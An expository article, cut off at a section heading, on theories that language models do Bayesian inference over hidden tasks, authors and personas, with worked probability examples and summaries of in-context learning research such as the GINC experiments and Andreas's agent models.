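# Language models as Bayesian inference over hidden authors and personas

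## Background: next-word prediction, hidden variables and Bayes' rule

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Text comes from many kinds of source, such as a physicist, a tax form, a liar or a character in a novel. The source affects which words come next, so inferring the kind of source can help a program predict them. According to one family of theories, language models do this by Bayesian inference, the standard statistical method for revising probabilities given new evidence. The model assigns a probability to each of many hidden tasks, authors or characters, revises those probabilities as the text comes in, and uses them to predict the next word. Some researchers have tested this and concluded that models do not update in a Bayesian way. Others defend a weaker version.

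### Predicting the next token

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, defines a language model as a conditional distribution, which gives the probability of each possible next token given the tokens before it. To produce text, the program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the earlier ones and repeats the process.

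Developers train the network with a penalty called log loss. At each position in a real document, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a probability of zero gives an infinite penalty. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) defines the loss for a whole sequence as the sum of these penalties. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the total.

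Developers call this first phase pre-training and the resulting network a base model. A base model continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or, because some documents are lists of questions, with more questions. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude need a second phase, post-training, which uses dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant and adjusts the network's weights until the Assistant's replies suit the developer. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, strictly distinguish the Assistant, a character in a dialogue, from the network, which predicts that character's lines.

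A prompt can also change a model's behaviour without any change to the model's weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, give the example of a prompt with three lines: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, gives "Polish" the highest probability. In a biography, "Marie Curie was" could just as well be followed by "a physicist" or "born in Warsaw", so the first two lines must have made a nationality more likely.

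Researchers disagree about why in-context learning happens. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, sort the theoretical explanations into four groups: circuits that copy earlier patterns, regression on the examples, a process like gradient descent inside the network's forward computation, and Bayesian inference over something the prompt leaves unstated. More than one of these explanations could be true. Zhou and colleagues describe work on regression tasks in which the networks' in-context predictions came to match Bayesian estimates as the networks grew, whatever circuits produced them.

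### Two authors

Suppose that one author, either A or B, wrote a text made up of short factual statements. Author A is careful, and each of A's statements is true with probability 0.95. Author B is careless, and each of B's statements is true with probability 0.4. A reader can check the statements but cannot see who wrote them. From experience with similar texts, the reader starts with a probability of 0.9 that the author is A and 0.1 that it is B.

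The author is a latent variable, meaning an unobserved quantity on which the observed text depends. The starting probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, are the prior. Now the first statement turns out to be false. The likelihood is the probability of this observation if a given author is the true one: 0.05 for A and 0.6 for B. Bayes' rule tells the reader to multiply each prior by its likelihood and rescale the products so that they sum to one. The result is the posterior:

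P(A, after one false statement) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.045 / 0.105 = 0.43

One false statement has turned A from a strong favourite into a slight underdog. A second one takes P(A) down to 0.06.

To predict the next statement, the reader averages the two authors' predictions, weighting each by that author's posterior probability. Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive. Before any evidence, the chance that the next statement is true is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.895. After one false statement it is 0.64, and after two it is 0.43, close to B's own rate of 0.4. The authors' habits stayed the same, and the prediction changed only because the reader learned more about who was writing. To an onlooker who didn't know about the two authors, the reader would seem to be picking up a pattern from examples, which is how in-context learning looks from outside.

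A reader could also pick the more likely author and ignore the other. After one false statement, that reader would pick B and predict 0.4, while the averaging reader predicts 0.64. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) calls picking one hypothesis model selection and averaging over them model averaging. Both use Bayes' rule to weigh the hypotheses, but only averaging yields the posterior predictive. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models sequences of coin flips and saw the output switch suddenly from random-looking to exact repetition, which they took as a sign of selection.

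Bayes' rule reweights the hypotheses on the reader's list but never adds a new one. If the text came from a third author who writes only falsehoods, the reader would become almost certain that B wrote it and would keep predicting 0.4 forever. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction between skill recognition, where a model selects a pattern it acquired in pre-training, and skill learning, where it acquires a new one from the prompt. The survey uses the Bayesian framework to explain recognition. The distinction is less sharp when the prior is broad enough, because a reader who starts with every possible rate of truthfulness on the list can identify the third author too.

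### The same example in log odds

The arithmetic is simpler in odds. The prior odds of A against B are 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. Each false statement multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.05 / 0.6, or 1/12. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log odds start at 2.197, and each false statement subtracts 2.485.

| Statements so far | Odds of A against B | Log odds | P(A) | Chance that the next is true |
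|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9 | 2.197 | 0.90 | 0.895 |
| one false | 3/4 | −0.288 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| two false | 1/16 | −2.773 | 0.06 | 0.43 |

A true statement adds the logarithm of 0.95 / 0.4, which is 0.865, so A needs about three true statements to offset one false one. The order of the statements doesn't matter, because a sum is the same in any order.

Log odds of L correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−L)). This is the sigmoid function, whose S-shaped curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so equal changes in log odds can produce unequal changes in probability. The first false statement lowers A's probability by 0.47, the second by 0.37, and a third would lower it by only 0.05, although all three are equally strong evidence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory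 of personas on this equation. If a model starts with low odds on a persona and the prompt gives many examples of how that persona answers, the theory predicts that the model's behaviour will change little at first, then switch rapidly, then level off. An abrupt change in behaviour therefore does not by itself show that a model has picked one hypothesis and dropped the rest, because averaging over hypotheses as evidence steadily accumulates can also produce a sharp curve.

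### Four claims that people run together

The statement that language models do Bayesian inference over hidden authors bundles at least four claims.

1. The optimality claim: when text comes from a mixture of hidden sources, the best possible predictor is the Bayesian mixture, that is, the posterior predictive.
2. The behaviour claim: a trained language model's predictions approximately match those of such a mixture.
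3. The representation claim: the model holds the posterior somewhere in its internal activations and uses it to make the prediction.
4. The person claim: the latent variable is a person, real or fictional, and not merely a topic or a format.

The optimality claim is a mathematical result that follows from how log loss scores predictions. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) states that a fully trained predictor approximates an average of the predictions for each task, weighted by the task's posterior probability, provided the network can represent this optimum. The paper also states that on a finite set of training sequences, the exact minimiser of the loss is the empirical distribution of those sequences, so a model that reached the minimum would reproduce its training text. The theorem gives no guarantee for sentences that nobody has written before, which real networks also have to predict.

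The behaviour claim therefore needs experiments, and the cleanest ones use artificial tasks for which the experimenter can compute the right answer. In the regression task of *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), each sequence has a hidden vector of weights drawn from a normal distribution, and the context consists of inputs with noisy outputs generated by that vector. The posterior over the vector and the posterior predictive both have exact formulas, so the experimenter can compare a small trained transformer (the network design behind most current language models) with the exact Bayesian prediction, point by point. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a work of philosophy, accepts such comparisons as evidence that a trained network can approximate Bayesian prediction in controlled tasks, but denies that any theorem extends the result to arbitrary prompts in natural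 language.

Matching a Bayesian reader's predictions does not settle whether a model represents a posterior over authors. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) carefully describes its trained predictors as behaving "as if they had a probabilistic model". In the two-author case, a program could store only the number of true statements, t, and the number of false ones, f, and look up its prediction in a table. Its predictions would match the Bayesian reader's exactly, but it would store no probability for either author. Yet the log odds equal 2.197 + 0.865t − 2.485f, so an inspector who knew those three numbers could calculate the posterior from the counts. Whether the program represents the posterior depends on how much of the calculation the inspector is allowed to do. Andreas sets a stricter standard for language models, under which a representation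 of the author must also be causally linked to the text the model then produces.

The arithmetic does not depend on the hidden variable being a person. If author A were renamed "encyclopaedia" and author B "satirical magazine", every figure in the table would stay the same. In the theory of Xie and colleagues, the hidden variable is a pattern of transitions, such as the usual order of a short biography from name to nationality to occupation. In the coin-flip experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, it is something like a tiny program that repeats "heads, tails, tails". Mao and colleagues let it be any hidden information that helps the prediction. The claim that the variable is a person needs further evidence, for instance that traits occur together as they do in human beings, so that a false statement about chemistry changes what the model predicts about the writer's history or manners.

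A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, a statistician can accept the optimality claim but deny that any existing chatbot comes near the optimum. An engineer might find a direction in a network's activations that tracks the speaker's honesty, but also find that the activation along that direction changes too slowly or depends on the order of the evidence. Those findings would support part of the person claim and count against the behaviour claim. The sections below examine each claim in turn.

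All four concern a trained model processing a context with fixed weights. The formal statement of the persona selection model also applies the Bayesian picture to training. In this account, pre-training supplies a distribution over personas, each post-training example is evidence about which persona the Assistant is, and the result is a posterior over Assistants. This claim about training needs its own evidence. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* points out that a network can make Bayesian predictions even if its training was not a Bayesian update over its weights.

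### Who holds what

Xie and colleagues hold that in-context learning results from the model inferring a hidden task or type of document. Andreas, and later Marks and colleagues, hold that much of what the model infers is an agent with beliefs, goals and a character, though Andreas claims only that current models do this sometimes and in part. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, conclude that it is not, because the models they tested violate the martingale property (the requirement that the expected value of a future belief equals the present belief). *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also reports that language models generally break Bayes' rule when they update in context, though it predicts that models with suitable tools will manage complex updates. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge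 Rationally*, take the intermediate view that a network's behaviour is a rational adaptation to its training data under limits on computation. They predict the outputs of small transformers almost perfectly without looking at the weights, which supports the behaviour claim for those transformers but leaves the representation claim open.

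## The case that in-context learning is inference over a hidden task

Most of the case for hidden-task inference rests on a short proof that the posterior predictive is the best possible prediction for text from hidden sources. Ortega and colleagues set out this argument for networks with memory in 2019, a year before the GPT-3 paper introduced in-context learning. Zhou and colleagues credit Xie and colleagues as the first to explain in-context learning itself as Bayesian inference.

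### Why log loss favours the Bayesian prediction

Write θ for the hidden task, P(θ) for its prior and P(x | θ) for the probability that the task produces the sequence x. A predictor π gives each sequence a probability π(x), which is the product of the probabilities it gives to the tokens one by one. Its expected log loss is

Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_x P(x | θ) [−log π(x)] = −Σ_x P(x) log π(x)

Here P(x) is the mixture Σ_θ P(θ) P(x | θ), the overall probability of x for someone who does not know the task. The task has disappeared from the right-hand side because the loss depends only on the sequence. Adding and subtracting log P(x) splits the loss into two sums:

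−Σ_x P(x) log P(x) + Σ_x P(x) log [P(x) / π(x)]

The sum on the left is the entropy of the data, which no predictor can change. The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between P and π, which measures how badly π approximates P. It is never negative and is zero only when π equals P, so the mixture is the best predictor of whole sequences.

The same holds token by token. Because a sequence's probability is a product over its tokens, the KL divergence is a sum over positions and contexts. Each context c (the tokens so far) contributes its own probability P(c) times the divergence between the true distribution of the next token and the predicted one. That contribution falls to zero when the predictor outputs P(y | c) for each possible next token y, and Bayes' rule expands this quantity into

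P(y | c) = Σ_θ P(θ | c) P(y | θ, c)

which is the posterior predictive.

The network doesn't need Bayes' rule programmed into it, because the training data already reflect the rule. If the careful author A from the earlier example writes 900 texts and the careless author B writes 100, about 45 of A's texts and 60 of B's will open with a false statement. The second statement will be true in about 67 of those 105 texts, or 64%. A network that learned only how often a true statement follows a false opening would predict 0.64, the same figure that the Bayesian reader reached by calculating a posterior, without ever needing to see an author's name. Ortega and colleagues call such data Bayes-filtered, because each next token is already a draw from the posterior predictive distribution.

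They illustrated the result with a small recurrent network trained on sequences of ten tosses from coins of random bias. After h heads in t tosses, the exact probability that the next toss is heads is (h + 1) / (t + 2), so an ideal predictor needs to store only the two counts. Plotted in two dimensions, the network's memory states formed a grid much like the grid of possible counts. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the claim on further prediction tasks and on bandit tasks, where an agent chooses repeatedly among gambles with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved like the Bayes-optimal ones, and each kind of agent could approximately simulate the other's internal computation.

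The proof assumes unlimited data, because a finite training set only approximates the expected loss. It also assumes that the network has enough capacity to represent the posterior predictive, including enough memory for whatever the prediction depends on, and that training reaches the minimum, which no one can guarantee for a large network. When these conditions hold only approximately, predictions can be badly wrong in rare contexts, because the expected loss weights each context by its probability P(c). If a context turns up once in a billion sequences, even a very bad prediction there adds almost nothing to the loss, so training does little to correct it. Ortega and colleagues note that a network's accuracy on inputs it never met in training, or on sequences longer than the training ones, depends on how well it generalises. A prompt made of worked examples is a rare kind of document,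 so a theory of in-context learning has to account for how networks behave in rare contexts.

### How the examples in a prompt select a concept

The Marie Curie prompt goes from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which an ordinary biography would not do. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a perfect predictor of ordinary documents would still find the right task in such an unnatural text.

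In their model of pre-training, each document has a hidden concept θ, drawn from a prior. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each. The next state depends only on the current one. In short biographies, the states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation", and the concept would determine their usual order.

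To write a prompt, someone picks a concept θ₀ and generates n examples from it independently. Each example has k tokens, of which the last is the answer and the others are the input. A delimiter such as a line break separates the examples, and a test input x follows them without its answer. Writing S for the examples, the perfect predictor gives an answer y the probability

p(y | S, x) = ∫ p(y | S, x, θ) p(θ | S, x) dθ

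By Bayes' rule, the posterior p(θ | S, x) is proportional to p(S, x | θ) p(θ). Dividing everything by p(S, x | θ₀), a constant that leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, gives

p(y | S, x) ∝ ∫ p(y | S, x, θ) × [p(S, x | θ) / p(S, x | θ₀)] × p(θ) dθ

Now define the average log likelihood ratio per example:

r_n(θ) = (1/n) log [p(S, x | θ) / p(S, x | θ₀)]

The expression in square brackets is then exp(n r_n(θ)). For the right concept, r_n is zero, so this factor is 1 however many examples there are. If r_n settles at −0.5 for some wrong concept, the factor is 0.007 after ten examples and 0.00005 after twenty. The prior p(θ) stays fixed while this factor shrinks exponentially, so even a wrong concept with a high prior eventually contributes almost nothing to the integral. Given enough examples, a model that averages over concepts therefore acts as if it had picked one.

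The hard part is to show that r_n settles below zero. If the examples were independent under the pre-training distribution, the law of large numbers would be enough, since the average log ratio would approach minus the KL divergence between the two concepts. But in a pre-training document each stretch of text depends on the one before it, and the joins between examples are improbable transitions under every concept, including the right one. To limit these effects, Xie and colleagues use the delimiter token, which shows that the process is in one of a few special states. This lets them factor the probability of the prompt into one term per example, with a bounded error in each.

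That error comes back with every new example. Evidence and error both grow in proportion to n, so a longer list of examples can't rescue a prompt in which the joins do more harm than each example does good. The requirement therefore applies to a single example. Xie and colleagues call it distinguishability, and it must hold for every wrong concept θ:

KL_1(θ₀ ‖ θ) + KL_2(θ₀ ‖ θ) + … + KL_k(θ₀ ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

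The term KL_j is the expected KL divergence between the prompt's distribution for the j-th token of an example and the distribution under concept θ. The left side is the information in one example that distinguishes the right concept from the wrong one. On the right, ε_start accounts for prompt examples that begin in unusual states, and ε_delim accounts for the transitions into and out of delimiters. The inequality means that each example must carry more information about the concept than the joins between examples can obscure.

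The size of ε_start is log(1/c), where c is a lower bound on the probability that the right concept gives to any starting state. If c is 0.01, ε_start is 4.6. If the delimiter causes no error and each token contributes 0.5 to the left side, nine-token examples contribute 4.5, which is too little, and ten-token examples contribute 5, which is enough. The delimiter error grows with the ratio between the highest probability of a delimiter under a wrong concept and the lowest under the right one. This is a reason to separate examples with something neutral, such as a line break, rather than a symbol that could belong to the input.

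When the condition holds, the perfect predictor's top answer converges to the best possible answer as n grows. A concept that fails the condition must predict nearly the same tokens as the right one, so confusing the two adds little error. With some additional assumptions, Xie and colleagues show that this extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k. In both results, tokens in the input count as evidence, so a line that begins with a person's name helps to identify the biography concept before any nationality appears.

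The theorem covers only the most probable answer, so a model could satisfy it while giving badly wrong probabilities. It also assumes that the network has learned the pre-training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept is one of the concepts that generated the training documents.

### The GINC experiments

To test whether real networks behave this way, Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called GINC (Generative In-Context learning). Each hidden state in GINC pairs one of ten entities, which could stand for people, with one of ten properties, which could stand for nationalities. Each pair always produces the same token, a meaningless string of letters. The entity stays the same from one step to the next with a probability of at least 0.9, while the property changes quickly in a pattern that the concept determines.

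The researchers generated 1,000 documents, about ten million tokens, from five equally likely concepts. They trained GPT-2-style transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, five times each. Then they tested the networks on prompts with 0 to 64 examples of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens, using 2,500 prompts for each combination. They counted an answer as correct if it was the most probable under the prompt's true concept, so random variation in the answers did not limit the score.

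In both kinds of network, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. The scores below are for 64 examples of ten tokens each.

| Network | Parameters | 50-token vocabulary | 100-token vocabulary | 150-token vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
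| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

A larger vocabulary makes the task easier because each token reveals more about the hidden state. The differences between networks are harder to explain. With the 50-token vocabulary, the 12-layer and 16-layer transformers had the same loss on held-out documents, 1.33, and Xie and colleagues take the larger network's higher accuracy as a sign that size helps in a way the loss does not show. The confidence intervals of those two scores overlap, so the comparison with the LSTM supports their point better. The LSTM's loss was slightly worse, at 1.35, but its accuracy was 11 points higher than the best transformer's. The researchers suggest that LSTMs may do well because they resemble hidden Markov models. Two networks that are about equally close to the optimum on ordinary documents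 can therefore differ greatly on prompts. This is consistent with the log-loss proof, since prompts contribute so little to the loss, and it makes a low training loss weak evidence that a network handles prompts as a Bayesian would.

In three further experiments the researchers removed parts of the set-up that the theory relies on, each time with a 4-layer transformer.

- They trained the network on documents from a single concept. Extra examples in the prompt then made no difference, which is what Bayes' rule implies for a reader with only one hypothesis.
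- They trained it on documents with random transitions, so that it saw every possible pair of neighbouring tokens but no consistent concept. In-context learning failed.
- They trained it on the normal five concepts and tested it with prompts from five new ones. In-context learning failed again.

These are the most persuasive results in the paper. If the network were merely picking up common pairs of tokens, we would expect it to succeed with the random transitions. The failure on new concepts is consistent with Bayesian updating, which never adds a hypothesis to the list.

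GINC also reproduced two oddities seen in GPT-3, one of which is sensitivity to the order of examples. Xie and colleagues took ten sets of four examples, tried all 24 orders of each, and found that accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points between orders of the same set. If the examples were independent given the concept, their order would not affect a Bayesian prediction. In GINC the joins make the examples slightly dependent, so even the exact posterior predictive could vary a little. The researchers do not report by how much, so it is unclear whether such large swings come from the joins or from the network's failure to match the exact prediction.

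Oddly, a prompt with no examples also sometimes beats a prompt with a few. When the researchers made the transitions closer to deterministic and used 12 concepts with a vocabulary of 100, accuracy dropped with the first examples and recovered as more were added. They hypothesize that the prompt's unnatural structure interferes with the network's predictions at first. That fits the distinguishability condition, because a join between unrelated examples is much less probable when transitions are nearly deterministic.

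In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-3 five worked examples from LAMBADA, a text-completion test, and then a short passage to complete. It scored 69.8% with short examples and 70.7% with examples about twice as long, even though the long ones resembled the test passage less. Repeating the five short examples to match the length gave 69.6%, while ten different short examples gave 71.4%. The theory predicts this order, but the gain from longer examples is under one point, too small to be strong evidence on its own.

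### Later theorems with weaker assumptions

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, drop three of Xie and colleagues' assumptions. The tasks can be any mixture of distributions, not only hidden Markov models, the network may learn the pre-training distribution imperfectly, and the guarantee holds for a finite number of examples. That number grows only polynomially as the required accuracy and certainty increase. As in Xie and colleagues' analysis, a likelihood ratio shrinks exponentially with each example. Because the inputs alone can identify the task, the result holds even when the labels in the prompt are randomly flipped. Wies and colleagues connect this to experiments in which random labels barely reduced accuracy, and conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning one.

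Some of their own assumptions are quite strong, though they call them "mild". Text on either side of a delimiter must be roughly independent given the task, every task must have a prior above some minimum, and every token must have a probability above some floor in every context. Their central lemma requires any two tasks to differ, in KL divergence per example, by more than eight times the logarithm of one over the token floor. Each token can contribute at most that logarithm, so an example needs more than eight tokens even if every token separates the tasks as sharply as possible. Lines as short as "Albert Einstein was German" therefore fall outside the lemma. Pre-training can be imperfect, but the network's probabilities must be close to the true ones after every possible string.

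Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, call that last requirement unrealistic. They also object that Xie and colleagues' assumption of an exact fit hides how pre-training affects in-context learning. They replace both assumptions with a bound on the pre-training error, which falls as the network gets deeper and the training set larger. Their model of the text is also more general. The inputs can have any distribution, and the concept governs how the hidden variable changes from one example to the next, which includes the hidden Markov model as a special case.

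For a perfectly trained network, Zhang and colleagues derive a limit on the extra loss from not knowing the concept. For every concept θ, the Bayesian mixture gives a sequence x at least the probability P(θ) P(x | θ), because that product is one of the terms it sums. Taking logarithms shows that the Bayesian predictor's total loss exceeds that of the best single concept θ by at most log(1/P(θ)). With five equally likely concepts, this limit is 1.61 however many examples the prompt contains, so the limit on the average extra loss per example shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t examples.

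The paper's main conclusion is that language models perform Bayesian model averaging without any change to their weights. It rests on a proposition that a perfectly trained network's prediction equals the posterior predictive, which Zhang and colleagues point out holds for any architecture. The proposition is therefore a version of the optimality claim and does not explain how a network reaches its prediction. For the mechanism, they show separately that a variant of attention (the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions) can encode the averaging, and that standard attention approaches this variant as the prompt gets longer. This establishes that a transformer could compute the average in that way, but leaves open whether training leads to that solution.

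Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, also move away from hidden Markov models. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, they build a linguistic model of sentences and bound the error of in-context learning by description length, the number of bits needed to specify something. Ortega and colleagues note that under an optimal code a hypothesis with prior P(θ) takes −log₂ P(θ) bits to describe, so hypotheses with shorter descriptions have higher priors.

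### Bayes-filtered transformers

All of these theorems assume that the text comes from a mixture of hidden tasks. Some researchers make this assumption true by generating the training data themselves. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) defines a Bayes-filtered transformer as one trained with log loss on sequences generated by drawing a task from a chosen prior and then drawing observations from that task. In the paper's experiments, every training step uses newly generated sequences, so the network cannot lower its loss by memorising them.

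Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, write the resulting prediction in a general form. They treat a task k as a complete rule that gives a probability k(y | c) for any next token y after any context c. With Π₀ as the prior over such rules, the prediction is

π(y | c) = ∫ k(y | c) Π(dk | c)

and the posterior after a context of n tokens, c₁ to cₙ, is

Π(dk | c) ∝ [k(c₁) × k(c₂ | c₁) × … × k(cₙ | c₁ … cₙ₋₁)] Π₀(dk)

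Replacing the integral with a sum over two authors gives the arithmetic of the earlier example. The factorisation separates how likely each continuation is under a given task from how likely each task is given the context, whereas a list of next-token probabilities shows only the combined result.

The theory makes exact predictions for coin flips. Aswadi and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of zeros and ones whose hidden rate of ones was equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. They then gave it a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros. Given this prompt, the exact posterior over the rate is the Beta(6, 28) distribution, and the probability that the next digit is a one is 6/34, or about 0.176. The researchers inferred the transformer's own prior and posterior from sequences it generated, and both were close to the exact distributions.

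The theory's formulas hold exactly only for what Baker and colleagues call the idealised Bayes-filtered transformer, which has infinite data and capacity and perfect optimisation. A trained network approximates them, and the approximation can fail systematically. For example, networks trained on a finite pool of tasks can predict as though the pool were unlimited.

Even with a known answer, comparing predictions can miss differences in the posterior. Aswadi and colleagues give a regression problem with two unknown coefficients and a single observation. Two different priors lead to posteriors with the same mean, 0.5 for each coefficient, but only one posterior has a single peak. Both posteriors give the same point predictions, so an experimenter who checked only those would wrongly conclude that the two models had the same posterior.

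Bayes-filtered transformers also have practical uses. Aswadi and colleagues include TabPFN in this class, a system that makes predictions from small tables of data. It learned from artificial datasets drawn from a prior its designers chose, and it handles a new table purely by in-context learning. They describe it as the state of the art for such tables. The Bayesian account is thus a working design principle in at least one field.

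### What changes with text from the web

In the coin experiment, the experimenter chose the prior and can compare the network's output with the exact Bayesian prediction, 0.176. Nobody chose the prior behind the web, so this check isn't possible for the words that follow "Marie Curie was". Calculating the exact posterior predictive would require knowing which sources produce human text, how common each one is, and how likely each is to produce any given sentence. Departures from the Bayesian answer are therefore much harder to detect. If a chatbot's prediction looks wrong, a defender of the theory can say that the prior was unusual, which makes the theory hard to refute unless it also restricts what the prior could be.

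Researchers also cannot easily check whether a given task was in the training data, which Xie and colleagues mention as one reason for building GINC. This difficulty matters because networks trained on GINC failed on new concepts, whereas Wies and colleagues cite evidence that large language models can learn tasks from a prompt that were absent from pre-training. Wies and colleagues leave open whether their theorem extends to such tasks. Xie and colleagues suggest one answer. If a concept has separable parts, such as a subject matter and a syntactic pattern, a model could recognise a familiar pattern applied to an unfamiliar subject, and the combination would look new although each part was old. On this view, there are many more hypotheses than tasks in the training data. The suggestion is plausible, but it makes the theory's predictions depend on how finely one divides a task.

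The most serious loss in moving from coin tosses to ordinary prose is that the data no longer settle what the hidden variable is. The sequences in the coin experiments are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the tosses leaves their probability unchanged. By de Finetti's theorem, any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws from a hidden distribution, which can be read from the long-run frequencies. Prose is not exchangeable, because reordering its words changes its probability. The same collection of texts can be described as a mixture over authors, subjects or document formats. These descriptions, if complete, all assign the same total probability to any given text, and so give the same optimal next-token predictions. Baker and colleagues use the name "latent posterior model" for both Xie and colleagues' theory of document concepts and the persona theory of Marks,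 Lindsey and Olah, and the formulas fit both.

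## The case that the hidden variable is a person

If mixtures over authors, subjects and formats can all give the same predictions, defenders of the persona theory need a reason to prefer authors. Their reason is that people write most text, and a writer brings the same beliefs, aims and habits to every page. One passage can therefore help predict another a thousand words away, even if the two cover different subjects. A network that learns from such text can lower its loss by inferring what the writer is like.

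Andreas's example is a sentence that introduces the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Up to the word "sentient", grammar and general knowledge are enough to predict the next word. After it, general knowledge is a poor guide, because hardly anyone thinks vegetables have feelings. A plausible continuation depends on what else a person with that belief would believe.

### Text as the product of beliefs and desires

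To make this precise, Andreas borrows the belief-desire-intention model from the philosophy of action. An agent has beliefs B about the world and desires D about its future. From these the agent forms an intention I to communicate something, and the intention leads to an utterance U. A collection of texts then comes from three random steps:

(B, D) ~ p_agent(B, D)

I ~ p_intention(I | B, D)

U ~ p_utterance(U | I)

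The training data contain only the utterances. Their distribution is the sum over everything hidden:

p(U) = Σ p_agent(B, D) p_intention(I | B, D) p_utterance(U | I)

A language model approximates a smoothed version of p(U), the distribution of text. This distribution has the same form as the mixture over tasks, with a state of mind in place of the task. Andreas calls this account a simplification, since some text comes from automatic processes and some people write with no particular message in mind.

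### An encyclopaedia by authors who disagree

Andreas tried the idea on an artificial encyclopaedia built from two lists of propositions, A and B. A third of the authors believe list A, a third believe list B, and the rest, type O, believe everything on both lists, including the contradictions. Each article has one author and consists of ten propositions that the author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small recurrent network on them without author labels.

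The encyclopaedia as a whole contradicts itself, but an A-type author's article never does. The trained network's articles followed this pattern. An A-type author could have written 31% of them, a B-type author 33%, and only an O-type author the remaining 36%. A linear classifier identified the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article.

That figure is close to the best any reader could do, assuming that each token is one proposition, the lists are equally long and don't overlap, and authors pick propositions at random. An A-type author then produces any given A proposition twice as often as an O-type author, who draws equally from both lists. Each A proposition doubles the odds of A against O, so five in a row make them 32 to 1. One proposition from each list proves that the author is O. A perfect reader therefore errs only when an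 O-type author takes all five propositions from one list, which happens one time in 16. The best possible accuracy is (1 + 1 + 15/16) / 3, or 97.9%. The network's state evidently held nearly all the information about the author, although a record of which lists had come up so far would have been enough.

Andreas also tested whether the state affects what the network writes. Starting the network in the average state from A-type articles produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text the rest of the time.

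Such a network will affirm a proposition in one article and contradict it in the next, so Andreas thinks it makes no sense to say that the network as a whole believes either claim. He attributes beliefs instead to the individual authors that the network models in a given context. A historian can similarly explain what an alchemist would have expected from an experiment without sharing that expectation. Andreas allows that a network has beliefs while it is imitating one author, but only in the thin sense in which a robot's mapping program has them.

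Real models do not always write like an author with coherent beliefs. Andreas quotes text from one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models in which a single narrator says that they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died and that she always made it for them as a child. One explanation Andreas offers is that training does not specify what the hidden variable should be, so the network can learn the wrong one.

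### The mixture over personas

Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, write the persona theory in the notation that Xie and colleagues used for tasks. With φ for a persona, x for the prompt and y for the answer,

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | x) dφ

and by Bayes' rule

p(φ | x) = p(φ) × p(x | φ) / p(x)

Examples are therefore more useful for bringing out a persona when the ratio p(x | φ) / p(x) is high. An example that the persona would endorse helps little if everyone else would endorse it too. Choi and Li estimated the numerator with a copy of the model fine-tuned on the persona's statements, and the denominator with the original model.

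The researchers tested this on 99 personas by asking models whether they would make a given statement. Llama-2, a chat model from Meta, gave the persona's answer 65.5% of the time with no examples, 79.7% with three random examples and 88.1% with the three with the highest ratios. The two other models also did better with the selected examples than with random ones. This is consistent with the formula, but also with any theory on which distinctive examples teach more than bland ones. Another result fits the formula less well. When the researchers named the persona and told Llama-2 to adopt it, the score fell to 53.9%, although a good Bayesian reader would take an explicit label as strong evidence.

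The formula also gives little information about what happens inside the network. *R$^2$A* (2026) describes a method for choosing personas to suit a task and uses almost the same integral, with one factor for selecting a persona and one for acting it out. It presents the factors as a way to divide behaviour by function, which does not require a separate module for each.

### How much context a rare component needs

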